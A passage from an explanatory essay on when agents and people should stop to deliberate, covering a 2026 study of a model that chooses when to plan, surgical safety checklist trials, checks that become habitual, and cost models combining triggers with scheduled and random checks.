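In *Efficient Agentic Reasoning Through Self-Regulated Simulative Planning* (2026), Deng, Hou and colleagues gave a model a similar choice in mathematics, science, data analysis and web searches. At each turn, a part of the model's reasoning called the *configurator* decides whether to make a new plan, continue with the old one or act without planning. A plan lists proposed actions and the situation the model expects after each.

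The model was trained on reasoning written by a stronger model. Another language model had marked the turns in this reasoning that needed planning and written out the plans. After this training, the 30-billion-parameter model answered 66.6% of questions correctly and used 4,925 tokens per task. A version that had to plan at every turn scored 65.2% and used 5,451 tokens.

The choice therefore saved about 10% of the tokens. The 1.4-percentage-point gain in accuracy is less certain, because the test used only 330 questions, each tried three times. A model trained on the stronger model's original reasoning, without added plans, used even fewer tokens (3,844) and scored 65.3%.

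Reinforcement learning then raised accuracy to 72.8%. The average plan reached 22.8% further ahead, while the share of turns with planning rose by only two percentage points. Deng and colleagues conclude that the model learned to plan further ahead rather than more often. But it had little room to plan more often, because it already planned on about 84% of turns. Deng and colleagues didn't test whether the configurator chose the right turns for planning, and they list this as future work.

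### Checklists in the operating theatre

Surgical teams use checkpoint deliberation when they stop to go through a safety checklist. The World Health Organization's version has 19 items, which the team covers before anaesthesia, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the theatre. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared results before and after eight hospitals in eight countries introduced the checklist. According to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*, deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients and complications from 11% to 7%.

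A much larger study didn't find this benefit. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) examined 101 hospitals after the province encouraged all of them to adopt checklists. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the study covered more than 100,000 operations in the three months before adoption and as many in the three months after. The death rate, 0.71% beforehand, did not fall significantly, and the complication rate went from 3.86% to 3.82%. If deaths had fallen by the same proportion as in 2009, there would have been roughly 350 fewer in the second period, aSdifference very unlikely to go undetected in a study of this size.

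Neither study randomly assigned hospitals to use the checklist, so other changes could have affected the results. In the first study, the checklist was meant to improve communication within the team, and patients did better even though teams didn't complete every item. Patient Safety Solutions notes that people have debated whether the checklist or a change in the hospitals' culture made the difference. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, found mixed results.

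Another explanation for the Ontario result is that the teams ticked the boxes on the form without really carrying out the checks. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted the hospitals' own reports of full compliance, according to The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*.

Trials of diagnosis suggest that what doctors do during a pause matters too. In 2010, Sílvia Mamede and colleagues found that doctors in training sometimes gave the wrong diagnosis because a case resembled one they had recently seen. Their accuracy improved when they reviewed the case step by step and looked for findings that didn't fit their diagnosis. In a 2014 trial, Geoffrey Norman and colleagues told some doctors to work quickly and others to be careful and thorough. The careful group took longer but was no more accurate. Both trials used written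 cases, so they don't show how well such pauses work with real patients.

### When the check becomes a habit

Repeating a check in the same words, with the same answer almost every time, can teach people to answer without thinking. A nurse who has asked "Is the site marked?" and heard "yes" at a thousand operations may start to hear "yes" before anyone has looked. In Norman and Shallice's terms, the question activates a well-learned schema for the answer, so the team can pause on schedule without deliberating.

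Suppose the agent checks every 100 steps, but only one check in five, chosen at random, involves any real examination. The schedule looks the same from outside, but a change now goes unnoticed for 450 steps on average instead of 50. By the interval formula, the loss from unnoticed shifts rises from 0.1 to 0.9 per step.

A check is harder to answer by habit if it requires new information. For example, the nurse could ask the surgeon to read the patient's name from the wristband and the planned operation from the consent form. If the driver only asked herself each Sunday whether her route was still all right, she would soon say yes automatically, so she should look at that week's list of road changes instead. Changing the order or timing of the questions might also help, though people can get used to variety.

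### A trigger with a guaranteed minimum of checks

An agent can combine the two approaches by deliberating whenever its trigger fires, and also at regular intervals in case the trigger has missed something. With a check every $K$ steps, the earlier example gives a cost per step of

$$0.02+0.01\,(1-m)+\frac{10}{K}+0.001\,mK.$$

The last term is smaller than for a schedule alone, because the checks only have to catch the shifts that the trigger misses.

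| Design | Cost with 5% missed | Cost with 50% missed | Cost with all missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger alone | 0.13 | 1.03 | 2.02 |
| Check every 100 steps | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Trigger and a check every 450 steps | 0.07 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| Trigger and a check every 200 steps | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Checking about every 450 steps is best if the trigger really misses only 5% of shifts. Checking every 200 steps does slightly worse in that case but much better if the trigger fails. Even when the trigger misses half of the shifts, combining it with checks every 200 steps does better than the schedule alone. These figures assume that every check detects the shift.

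Control engineers have also combined timing with triggers, mainly to limit how often a system measures or acts. *Periodic event-triggered control* (Heemels, Postoyan and colleagues, 2015) describes controllers that test the trigger's condition at regular times and act only if it holds. *Sporadic control of first order linear stochastic systems* reports that event-triggered control can still outperform periodic control when a minimum time must pass between corrections. These designs don't protect against a trigger that fails to fire when it should. That protection requires a maximum time between deliberations.

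Random checks can also estimate how often the trigger misses an error, which its alarms can't reveal. Suppose an agent deliberates on a random 1% of the steps where its trigger doesn't fire, or about 100 out of 10,000. If four of those checks find that the default was wrong, the default is probably wrong on about 4% of the steps where the trigger doesn't fire, although with so few checks the true figure could be from about 1% to 10%. The designer could then lower the trigger's threshold or schedule more checks.

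Neither scheduled nor random checks reliably prevent a mistake that can't be undone. If the robot in the box-pushing puzzle is about to push a box into the wrong corner, a check 50 steps later is too late. The designer needs a checkpoint immediately before any irreversible action, like the surgical team's pause before the first cut. This requires knowing beforehand which actions are irreversible, and a shift can change that too. For example, a push that was easy to reverse on an open floor becomes permanent once someone puts up a wall behind the robot.
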